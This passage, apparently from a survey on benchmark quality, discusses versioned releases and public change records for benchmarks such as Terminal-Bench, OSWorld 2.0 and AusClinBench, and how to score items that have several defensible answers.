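Benchmarks need repeated repair, because new faults can appear after release. Of the 28 faults that *Benchmarks as Software* found in Terminal-Bench, 12 appeared after release, when software that the tasks depend on changed. The paper recommends numbered releases with a public record of every change. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, never edits a published release. It issues a new one that locks the versions of the tasks, websites, code and system images, and it compares results only within a release.

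*AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, has a change history that lets readers check what each score means. In September 2026 its makers converted nine questions to a different format and reran every model on them. In October they corrected the answer to a question on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline, and rescored the stored replies. They marked results as unmeasured for runs where the models had been given the rule, presumably because the rule was out of date.

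In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. It should include manual review results, the tests' unstated requirements, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. He criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without the labels for each task. With those labels, anyone with stored results could compute scores on the sound tasks alone.

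Publishing corrected answers makes it easier for models to memorise them. Listing only the faulty items and the kind of fault in each would avoid most of that risk and still be enough to compute a second score. For joined texts, the list should also give the position of each join and the documents the annotators compared.

### Items with several defensible answers

Some disputed items can't be corrected because more than one answer is reasonable. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a model that finds every object matching a phrase in an image. Three people annotated each phrase in its main test set, and the scorer compares the model's output with each annotation and keeps the best score. A model therefore isn't penalised for choosing one reasonable reading over another, but it can also get credit for matching a different annotator on every item, which no consistent person would do.

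Accepting the old answer along with the corrected one has a similar drawback. *Hard or Mislabeled?* did this for photographs from ImageNet-Hard, and the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the corrected classes gave the model credit for 26% of its original errors but took away credit for 13% of its original successes, which would put it at about 64%. Most of the 8-point gain therefore depended on still accepting labels that the correction had rejected. The scorer should accept the old label if reviewers still consider it defensible and drop it if they consider it wrong.

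In a coreference key, annotators can add the links they are sure of and mask the ones they can't decide on. In the earlier example of 100 sampled links across joins, the scorer would count the 80 accepted links as correct and the 14 rejected ones as errors, and leave out the 6 undecided ones.
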